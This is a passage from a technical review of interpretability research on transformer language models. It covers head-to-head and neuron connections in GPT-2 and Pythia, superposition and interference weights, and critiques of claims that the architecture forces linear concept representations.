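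This is good evidence that the channels are low-dimensional, but not that they are private, since several inhibition heads send their signals to L9H9. When the team searched the weights for other heads connected through one of the components already found, they recovered almost the whole name circuit. *Beyond Components* (2025) also treats single directions as the units that matter. It reports that different singular directions of one GPT-2 head, L9H6, have different functions, such as marking important entities and handling the start of a sequence.

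Merullo and colleagues also found a task in which many items share one small subspace. The model reads a list of objects to buy, then a second list with one object missing, and must name the missing object. They set three inhibition components to a grid of values and recorded which object attention head L9H9 attended to. With short lists, each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space. At around 9 or 10 objects, the regions shrank and began to break up.

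Moving the three components to the right region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent for three objects. For eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The crowding may therefore explain part of the model's trouble with long lists. But the experiment does not show that the model uses exactly three dimensions, since the team left out L7H3 because it had the least effect and because three dimensions are easier to plot.

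### A map of every connection

Merullo and colleagues started from a known circuit, whereas Wang scored every possible connection in seven models, from GPT-2 small to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, without first choosing a task. The null model is a random orientation of the same matrices, as in the earlier example of two heads.

Wang calls head pairs that score more than two standard deviations above chance super-coupled, and pairs that score that far below it avoidant. In randomly initialised models, only 2 or 3 per cent of pairs were super-coupled and about 2 per cent were avoidant. After training, 70 to 89 per cent were one or the other, depending on the model, so this departure from chance is learned.

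Wang also measured the scores at several points during the training of Pythia-160M. The table shows the percentages of head pairs that scored at least two standard deviations above chance and at least two below, grouped by how the signal enters the later head.

| Training step | Keys (above / below) | Queries (above / below) | Values (above / below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
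| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
| 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Strong coupling developed first, and most avoidance developed after step 1,000. Pythia-2.8B showed the same order. Elhage and colleagues had earlier reported a hint of avoidance: most pairs in their two-layer model scored far below random matrices. Wang's measurements are much better evidence, because the earlier remark accompanied the diagram with the faulty norm calculation.

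The connections through values are mostly avoidant in all seven models, and Wang does not know why. A virtual attention head is a connection through values, so this pattern fits the earlier finding that virtual heads had little effect in a small two-layer model.

Avoidant pairs are usually far from perpendicular. The pair L4H7 and L8H10 scores 15.7 standard deviations above chance, while a perpendicular pair would score 36 below. One standard deviation is therefore 1/36 of the chance level, and the pair's $C^2$ is about 1.44 times what random orientation would give. By this measure, a pair would count as avoidant if its $C^2$ were just 6 per cent below chance. The typical avoidant connection through values in GPT-2 small scores 10 standard deviations below chance. If its spread were like this pair's, its $C^2$ would still be 72 per cent of the chance level. These differences are statistically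 clear, but they do not amount to separate subspaces.

Scores above chance are also common among trained heads. In GPT-2 small, 47 per cent of the scores are at least two standard deviations above chance. The null model treats all directions in the stream alike, but trained components may all mainly use the same few directions, which would raise many scores. To identify individual connections, Wang therefore used a stricter test that compared each one with other trained connections of the same kind between layers the same distance apart. Only 1,051 of 28,512 possible head-to-head connections passed.

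Many of those connections come from heads that write to subspaces many later heads read from. Heads in the first two layers tend to do this, and the previous-token head L4H11 has the strongest connection through keys to every induction head. Yamagiwa and colleagues likewise found that L4H7 and L4H11 overlap strongly with the key subspaces of many later heads.

### Removing a community of heads

Wang ran a clustering algorithm on the selected connections, and it divided most of the heads in GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of heads matched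 for size and layer.

Freezing any set that includes all the induction heads should do a lot of damage, so the result for the other 25 heads is more informative. Freezing those 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent of the advantage, compared with 2.8 per cent for matched sets. Freezing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8 per cent. The clustering, which used only the weights, had therefore found other heads that matter for copying.

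In GPT-2 medium, freezing the community destroyed 93.4 per cent of the copying advantage, while freezing controls destroyed 2.0 per cent. The results are less clear in some other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets of the same size from outside the community destroyed 63.5 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing random sets from outside it destroyed 2.9 per cent. Freezing layer-matched sets destroyed 90.5 per cent, but those sets had to include 222 of the community's heads.

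Freezing a head removes everything it sends to later components. The experiment therefore shows that the community does most of the copying, but it doesn't test whether its members communicate through dimensions that other heads don't use.

### Connections between neurons

Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so neurons are the simplest case in which to look for separate subspaces. One MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and at most 768 of them could write in mutually perpendicular directions.

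Wang compared the writing direction of every neuron in GPT-2 small with the reading direction of every neuron in the layers after it, about 623 million pairs. The trained model had 140,927 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, while random directions would give about 14. In 2,066 pairs, which Wang calls wires, the cosine was at least 0.5, and chance would give essentially none. But the pairs above 0.2 make up only about 1 in 4,400, and most of the others closely follow the chance distribution.

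On ordinary text, the activations of pairs of connected neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests the connections matter, although two neurons can also be correlated because both respond to the same words. Testing the connection would require changing one neuron's activation and measuring the other's.

The census cannot detect avoidance between individual neurons, because two random directions are already almost perpendicular. An exactly perpendicular pair scores only 0.7 standard deviations below chance.

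The connections from neurons to induction heads are also spread out. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1 per cent of the copying advantage. Freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for matched random neurons. The weights therefore identify neurons that matter for copying, but no small group of them has a dedicated channel to the induction heads.

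### From alignment to a separate channel

Two components that line up have a separate channel only if the model also sends a signal along the directions they share and other components make little use of those directions.

Wang's scores show which signals could pass, but not whether they do. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) offers a reason for this difference by describing each head as a gated channel. Information can pass between two tokens when they activate a matching pair of QK directions and the source token also activates an OV input direction, all with large singular values. A head may therefore have a strong connection in its weights that stays inactive on a given text.

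Low scores don't rule out a channel either. The table of scores showed that a pair can share one direction out of 64 and still score well below chance. The inhibition heads are a real example, since scores for whole heads missed a signal that the model uses. So some avoidant pairs could have narrow channels that the overall score doesn't detect.

One way to better measure what components actually communicate is to give more weight to directions in which the residual stream varies on real text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They examined a layer in which most heads help attend to the previous token, to test whether those heads move different information. The subspaces the heads read from were about as similar to each other as random subspaces, or slightly less similar, and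 the subspaces they write to were about as similar as random ones, or slightly more.

Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak, but their heading for the passage still describes the behaviour as using "non-overlapping subspaces". Overlap near the random level is the default, so it is not evidence that training has separated the heads. Their results also suggest that a head may be the wrong unit to look at. Removing a single query-weight component that spans several heads sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

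The most direct way to test whether a channel serves only one purpose is to delete it and see what else breaks. In each of six models, Wang found two directions that are critical for copying repeated text. Wang added up how strongly every head, the embedding and the unembedding connect to each direction, took the ten directions with the highest totals, and kept the two most closely tied to position rather than token identity. The table shows the effect of deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer.

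| Model | Copying advantage destroyed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent of the advantage and raised the loss by at most about 0.2 nats. A rise of 1.3 nats means the model gives the correct next token, on average, a little over a quarter of its former probability. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 9.7 nats removes nearly everything the model has learned.

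These two directions are therefore essential for copying, but other computations also depend on them. This is unsurprising, because the method selects directions that many components use. In GPT-2 small, the directions were more selective for copying than the top two principal components of the model's activations. Deleting the principal components destroyed a similar share of the copying advantage but raised the loss more, by 7.0 nats. In Pythia-2.8B the directions were less selective, since deleting them raised the loss by 9.7 nats, compared with 7.2 nats for the principal components.

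### Separate subspaces for separate variables

Even if heads and neurons share dimensions, a model could keep different pieces of information apart. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small transformers trained on artificial data do this.

Five hidden processes ran in parallel, and each produced a symbol at every step. The researchers combined the five symbols into one of 432 tokens, so the separate symbols weren't visible in the token. To predict the next token well, a model has to track how likely each process is to be in each of its states, given the text so far. For a process with three states, this takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Tracking five such processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

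Both methods predict equally well when the processes are independent, so the task does not require the smaller representation. After training, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the residual stream, whereas tracking combinations would have required 135. The main model's stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the 242 needed to track combinations in full, but models with 480 gave similar results.

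The subspaces for the five processes also became nearly perpendicular. Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time and counted the dimensions that the activations used. The five counts added up to 14, while the combined data used 12 dimensions. These totals would be equal if the subspaces were exactly perpendicular. Before training, each process used about as many dimensions as all five together, so their subspaces overlapped almost completely, which makes the later separation a learned regularity.

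Training favoured separation even when this made predictions worse. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. This made the best estimates for the five processes depend on one another, so tracking the processes separately loses information. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and at higher noise levels they expanded again later. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, showed some of this tendency too, so it does not seem to depend on the transformer architecture.

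These experiments concern variables in the data, not heads. A head could write to the subspaces of several variables, or share one variable's subspace with other heads. The artificial data had only five variables, which fit easily into the stream. Shai and colleagues expect larger models to face even more pressure to separate variables, because tracking combinations quickly becomes impossible, but they did not test language models. A stream of 768 dimensions has room for 384 perpendicular two-dimensional subspaces, so a model that tracks more variables than that must let some subspaces overlap.

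## How much do signals in the residual stream interfere with each other?

If a model stores more features than its residual stream has dimensions, some of them must interfere, but the interference may do little harm. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, scored a random sample of the connections in a one-layer transformer. About 40 per cent of them made the model's predictions worse on average, but their total harm was only about 8 per cent of the total benefit from the connections that helped.

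### More features than dimensions

A feature here is a property of the text, such as being written in French, that the model represents by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the property applies. Superposition means representing more features than the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a component that reads one feature also picks up part of another. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that some decoder be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

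Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a cosine of -1/2. If only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, -1/2 and -1/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to 0, which recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the stream is the same as if none were active. No decoder can distinguish those two cases, so this arrangement works only if the features are rarely active together.

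Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off for two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is independently present on 1 per cent of inputs, both are present on 1 input in 10,000. A ReLU decoder fails only on those inputs and explains about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains only half of it, however rare the features are.

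### How many directions fit

High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. To see why, draw $m$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, with every entry equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The chance that a given pair has a cosine larger than $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is below $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Whenever that number is below 1, a suitable set of $m$ directions must exist, which gives room for at least

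$$m \approx e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

directions. In 768 dimensions, this guarantees about 2,200 directions with all cosines within 0.2 of zero, or 32 million with all cosines within 0.3. Doubling the dimensions squares the count, so 1,536 dimensions have room for at least 4.7 million directions at the stricter limit.

As with the heads' subspaces, training can't reduce the average overlap much below chance. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least $n(n-d)/d$. With 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.00128, while random directions give 0.00130. Training can still affect which features overlap, for example by giving the largest overlaps to features that seldom occur together.

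### How many features a linear probe can read

Nearly perpendicular directions are useful only if later layers can read sums of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions this takes under these assumptions:

- The stream is a weighted sum of $m$ feature directions, with weights between -1 and 1.
- At most $k$ features are active at once.
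- Each feature has a linear probe, a fixed vector whose dot product with the stream must match the feature's strength to within $\epsilon$.
- The probes must work for every allowed combination of features.

The smallest sufficient number of dimensions then satisfies

$$c_\epsilon\, \frac{k^2}{\log k}\, \log\frac{m}{k} \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; C_\epsilon\, k^2 \log m,$$

where $c_\epsilon$ and $C_\epsilon$ depend only on the permitted error. The lower bound also assumes that $\epsilon$ is below 1/2 and that $m$ is large compared with $k^3$.

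The upper bound follows from the random vectors above. If every pair of directions has a cosine smaller than $\epsilon/k$ and each direction serves as its own probe, the active features add less than $k \times \epsilon/k = \epsilon$ of interference to any reading.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues put the response of every probe to every feature in an $m$-by-$m$ matrix. The matrix has rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Such a matrix has high rank if all its other entries are small, so if $d$ is too low, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$. There are so many of these pairs that some probe must respond this strongly to $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together makes the probe's reading wrong by more than $\epsilon$.

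The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed rises roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. For a million features with 10 active, the random construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to keep the error below 0.5 in the worst case, when all the interference has the same sign. Interference from random directions mostly cancels, so in 768 dimensions, ten other features of strength 1 typically shift a reading by only $\sqrt{10/768}$, or about 0.11.

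A nonlinear decoder that searches for the smallest set of active features consistent with the stream needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. Linear probes need more, even with a bias and a ReLU added to each. This doesn't contradict the two-feature example, where a ReLU helped a great deal, because that example averages over inputs, while Garg and colleagues require success on every combination.

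Garg and colleagues also show that two features can have overlapping directions without interfering. Suppose "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ to the stream and "happy" adds $(1, 1)$. The cosine between them is 0.71, but the probe $(1, -1)$ still reads "cat" perfectly and the probe $(0, 1)$ still reads "happy" perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

The upper bound describes what is possible, and it covers only storage. Computing new features takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues report Adler and Shavit's (2024) result that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network of width $d$ with fixed depth and precision can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ new features if it must be able to handle every task in the family.

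### Overlap in trained models

Training determines whether a network uses superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a long list of features. With strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, the networks stored only the most frequent features. Without strong weight decay, networks of the same width could store nearly all the features in overlapping directions, and their loss was then lower.

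Liu and colleagues also looked for superposition in four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature. These models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps between token vectors in the output matrix were roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as in the toy networks. But the squared cosine between random vectors in $d$ dimensions also averages $1/d$, so an untrained output matrix would show the same trend.

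The loss is better evidence because it depends on training. It was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. But other theories also predict power laws, and the overlap measurements cover only the output matrix, not the middle layers.

Some overlap may be useful, so the size of an overlap is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a network to compress records of which words occur in pieces of internet text. When features tend to occur together, the network can arrange them so that each strengthens the reading of the other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models use overlap to encode relations between concepts, based on a fairly small set of features that people had rated. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues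 found that overlap between apparently unrelated features carries over from one model to another, which suggests that even this overlap may not be random.

### Exact weights without a function

The virtual weight between two components is an entry in a product of matrices. For example, the weight of the direct connection from a token to a logit is the dot product of the token's embedding and the logit's unembedding vector.

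A virtual weight can be exact without serving any purpose. Return to the three features in two dimensions, and suppose the network's task is to pass each one through unchanged. The ideal table of connections has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The actual table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All nine entries correctly describe the network's linear connections, but the task requires only the three on the diagonal. The other six result from representing three features in two dimensions. Researchers call such by-products interference weights.

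*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a larger version with 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, in 20 dimensions. Only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights serve the task. If all the feature directions have length 1, the bound on total overlap means the other 9,900 have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. The first is based on the difference between the observed weight and the weight an uncompressed network would have. The second is based on whether removing the weight raises the loss. They also trained the model twice from different random seeds and found that the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

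In this first model, one could find the useful weights by their size. A second model had to learn a more complicated set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions, and its useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues call the results very preliminary. They also chose the settings, including stopping the first model's training early, to reproduce patterns already seen in a language model.

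### Scoring the connections of a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has one layer, four heads, 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It doesn't use normalisation, so the virtual weights aren't multiplied by a varying scale.

They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a separate network that predicts the MLP's output using 4,096 features, few of which are active at a time. They then added back the transcoder's error on each token, so the rewritten model gives the same output as the original. The rewritten model's virtual weights fall into six families.

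| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions directly to logits | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions directly to features | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through the heads' OV circuits | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions to features, through the heads' OV circuits | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, through the QK circuits | 104.9 |
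| Total | 331.4 |

The rewritten model has more than 100 virtual weights for every parameter of the original, so training could not set each one independently.

Turner and colleagues gave the weights two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

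where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can have a tiny effectiveness if its target is always implausible when its source is active. With $w = 2$ and $s = 1$, the score at a single position is 0.5 if $p_j$ is 0.5, but only about 0.0002 if $p_j$ is 0.0001.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, so harmful weights have negative scores. At a single position, the change in loss is

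$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One harmful weight affects how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows the token "IN". This weight is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit, and it connects to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The second term of the formula is therefore always 0 and the first is always negative, so removing this weight can only lower the training loss. Other paths outweigh its effect, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and both follow "IN" in the training text.

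A feature's largest weights can be helpful, as they are for a Chinese text feature whose largest weights lead to pieces of Chinese characters. In contrast, a feature for the ends of French and other European words has large but ineffective or harmful weights to Arabic tokens. Ranking weights by effectiveness moves these down, though some harmful weights remain among the effective ones.

To compare the scores across the whole model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and only helpful ones were at the top. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The model therefore has interference, but training has kept it out of the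 weights that most affect the output.

Many virtual weights can also be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss on new text from 3.38 nats by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing 99 per cent, which leaves about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters, seriously worsened the model's predictions.

In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7 per cent had no effect. The 47.6 per cent figure alone is weak evidence that the weights serve a function, because a weight that affected the loss in a random direction would be helpful about half the time. The sizes of the effects are more informative. About 2.4 per cent of the weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total benefit, and 13.6 per cent accounted for 99 per cent.

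After Turner and colleagues removed interference, tens of millions of helpful weights remained, more than the original model has parameters. They had hoped for a set of connections small enough to read. They suspect the problem is their use of tokens and features as units, and that better units would give a sparser description.

### From one small model to larger ones

The experiment covers one model at one width, so it can't show how interference changes as models grow. Because the model has only one layer, the experiment also leaves out connections between layers, where interference could accumulate or later components could correct it. The model trained on only about 98 million tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Some transcoder features also responded to several unrelated things, but this does not affect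 the "utions" example, which involves only tokens and logits.

The evidence from larger models is indirect. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. In an 18-layer research model, this was true even of a significant share of the largest positive weights. The unused weights may be interference, but some could matter on rare text outside the sample. A strong negative weight might also prevent two features from being active together.

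Averages over ordinary text can also miss harm from unusual inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 toy model in which Anthropic researchers made small changes to the input that activated many overlapping features at once, so their interference added up instead of cancelling. With changes no larger than a tenth of the average input, the model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. A weight that hardly matters on ordinary text could therefore matter under attack.

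## Does the architecture force concepts to be represented as linear directions?

The architecture guarantees a linear direction only for quantities defined by the model's output, such as how much higher it scores one next token than another. Whether a model represents concepts like "France" or "Monday" linearly depends on what it has learned. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models do represent such concepts linearly. Researchers disagree about what causes linear representation, partly because they mean different things by the hypothesis.

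### Reading, changing and storing a concept

The name covers at least three claims:

- A linear probe can read the concept, which means that some fixed vector $w$ and bias $b$ recover it from the stream $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$.
- Adding a fixed vector to the stream changes the concept in the model's later behaviour.
- The concept is itself a direction, so the stream is a sum of fixed vectors, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept applies.

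The earlier example shows how these claims differ. "Cat" has direction $(1, 0)$ and probe $(1, -1)$, and "happy" has direction $(1, 1)$ and probe $(0, 1)$. Adding the "cat" direction raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged. Adding the "cat" probe raises the "cat" reading by 2 but also lowers the "happy" reading by 1, so the best vector for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it.

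*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims. Researchers often use probes and steering vectors interchangeably because both are lists of $d$ numbers, but they transform differently when the stream's coordinates change. If $h$ becomes $Ah$ for some invertible matrix $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $(A^{-1})^\top w$ to give the same readings. The two rules agree only if $A$ preserves lengths and angles.

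Whether a linear probe can read a feature is also separate from whether the model stores it as a direction. The bounds from Garg and colleagues imply that a model can store more features as directions than linear probes can read. A probe can also read a feature that the model does not store as a direction. If the stream is $(x, x^2)$, the probe $(1, 0)$ reads $x$ perfectly, but doubling $x$ does not double the vector.

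There are three main positions on why linear methods work so well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) calls their success "a consequence of architectural necessity". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes linear structure to training, particularly next-token prediction and gradient descent. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats linear structure as an empirical regularity that holds approximately for many high-level concepts, with exceptions.

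### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez and colleagues base their claim on a theorem about transformers with four properties: layer outputs add to the stream, the OV circuits and the unembedding are linear maps, the same weights apply at every position, and the logits are a linear function of the final stream. Standard transformers have these properties if we ignore normalisation.

A feature $f$ gives each context $c$ a value, such as the country that a passage describes. Saurez and colleagues call a feature *communicable* if it meets two conditions. At least two contexts must share a value, and a fixed vector $\phi$ must exist such that

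$$\phi^\top W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c,$$

where $h(c)$ is the stream vector, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $g$ turns each value into a number. An OV circuit can take the place of $W_U$. The theorem is that for any communicable feature, some subspace that does not depend on the context contains the "$f$-relevant" part of the stream.

The proof takes three steps:

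1. Let $w = W_U^\top \phi$. Then $w \cdot h(c) = g(f(c))$ in every context.
2. If two contexts have the same value, their stream vectors have the same dot product with $w$, so they differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$.
3. Split each stream vector into a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along $w$ lies on the same line in every context, and that line is the required subspace.

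The argument is valid, but its first step restates the definition. A communicable feature is one that a single linear probe can read in all contexts, and the theorem is that such a feature has a fixed direction. The proof doesn't depend on the additive stream or the shared weights, and it would still work if $h$ were a lookup table. The theorem is therefore a conditional identity, and whether a real model's features meet its condition is an empirical question.

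A model can also use a feature that fails the condition. Suppose two coordinates of the stream, $a$ and $b$, are each 1 or -1, and the feature is whether they match. No linear probe can read this, as the section on counting shows. Two neurons in a later MLP can, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a - b - 1)$$

equals 1 when the coordinates match and 0 when they don't. The MLP could then write its answer along a single direction, which would make the feature linear from that layer on, but nothing in the architecture requires it to have been linear before.

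The "$f$-relevant" subspace in the theorem is only what one probe reads, and the stream may contain information about the feature outside it. For example, suppose $s$ and $b$ are each 1 or -1, and the stream is $(s, b, sb)$. The probe $(1, 0, 0)$ reads $s$ in every context, so the theorem applies and the subspace is the first axis. But the product of the other two coordinates is also $s$, so they determine the feature too.

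A smaller problem is that the definition allows $g$ to be constant, so setting $\phi = 0$ would make every feature with a repeated value communicable. Requiring $g$ to assign different numbers to different values fixes this.

The architecture guarantees one kind of linear feature, the log-odds between two next tokens discussed earlier, but this guarantee covers only the model's output at the last layer. The architecture allows other concepts to be represented linearly without requiring it. For example, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer that keeps grammatical symbols in low-dimensional linear subspaces, which shows that such a representation is possible.

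### Replacing the linear readout

To support their theorem, Saurez and colleagues tested whether a linear readout shapes what a network learns. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 96, and replaced the usual linear unembedding with an MLP. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting it influence the network. The MLP reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while the linear probe reached about 20 per cent.

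In some runs, the network arranged its number embeddings in an ordered circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear structure is possible with a nonlinear readout but necessary only with a linear one. They do not report how many runs they made or how many produced the circle.

The experiment is good evidence that training alone does not always make answers linearly readable. The other half of the conclusion needs no experiment, because if a network with a linear readout is 95 per cent accurate, that readout is itself a linear probe with 95 per cent accuracy.

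It also concerns only the final layer. In the middle of a language model, the remaining blocks act as a nonlinear readout, much like the MLP in this experiment. By the same reasoning, the architecture allows middle layers to represent concepts nonlinearly, and researchers most often look for concept directions in those layers.

### Tokens as directions

Saurez and colleagues also argue that a token provides the direction for its own concept, so the vector for "France" should point the same way as the France-related part of other texts. They tested this on the attention heads of LLaMA3-8B, using prompts that describe a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each head, they compared the class token's vector with the average vector for prompts about the same class and with those for other classes. In their figure, the token's vector was closer to the average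 for its own class in 86.0 to 97.6 per cent of heads, depending on the dataset. The paper's text gives a slightly higher range.

Comparing classes with each other rules out the explanation that all the vectors are similar. But the paper reports no control with random weights or shuffled labels, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment comes from the architecture. The heads are also not independent tests, because they all read from the same residual stream, and one chance resemblance between a token and a set of prompts could appear in many heads at once.

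The classification results suggest that learning matters. Saurez and colleagues used the class-token vectors to sort sentences into six emotions. The best head was 52.4 per cent accurate in LLaMA3-8B but 17.4 per cent accurate in GPT-2 small, barely above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Both models have the four properties that the theorem assumes. GPT-2 small did contain information about the emotions, because choosing the emotion whose name the model gave the highest probability was 49.8 per cent accurate.

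### Explanations from training and data

Jiang and colleagues model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The model scores a token $y$ in context $x$ by the dot product $f(x) \cdot g(y)$ and applies a softmax, so

$$\log \frac{p(\text{queen} \mid x)}{p(\text{king} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big).$$

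Suppose the model gives this ratio the same value for every pair of words that differ only in gender, in every context that leaves gender open. Then $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ and $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$ have the same dot product with all those context vectors, so the two differences must be equal except for any component perpendicular to all of those vectors. This is another conditional identity, but its condition is about what the model has learned. The condition holds, for example, when the model has learned the correct probabilities and the concepts are independent in the training data.

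Matching ratios are a strong requirement, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't need them. When the context settles the gender, words of the other gender should have a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Many sets of vectors would lower the loss, but they prove, for a simplified problem with one concept and fixed context vectors, that gradient descent makes the differences for all word pairs point in the same direction. A further result lets both the word and context vectors change if they start out perpendicular and equally long.

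In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 0.997. Alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, but still much stronger within a concept than between concepts. The simulations used tables of vectors instead of a transformer, and Jiang and colleagues write that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". However, both arguments assume a linear readout, in which scores are dot products. The modular-division network has no such readout, so its behaviour does not contradict them. The theory also covers only the final context vectors and the unembedding, not the middle layers.

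Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace linear structure back to the text itself. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of these frequencies. When every entry depends only on the distance around a cycle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, so month $m$ gets leading coordinates proportional to

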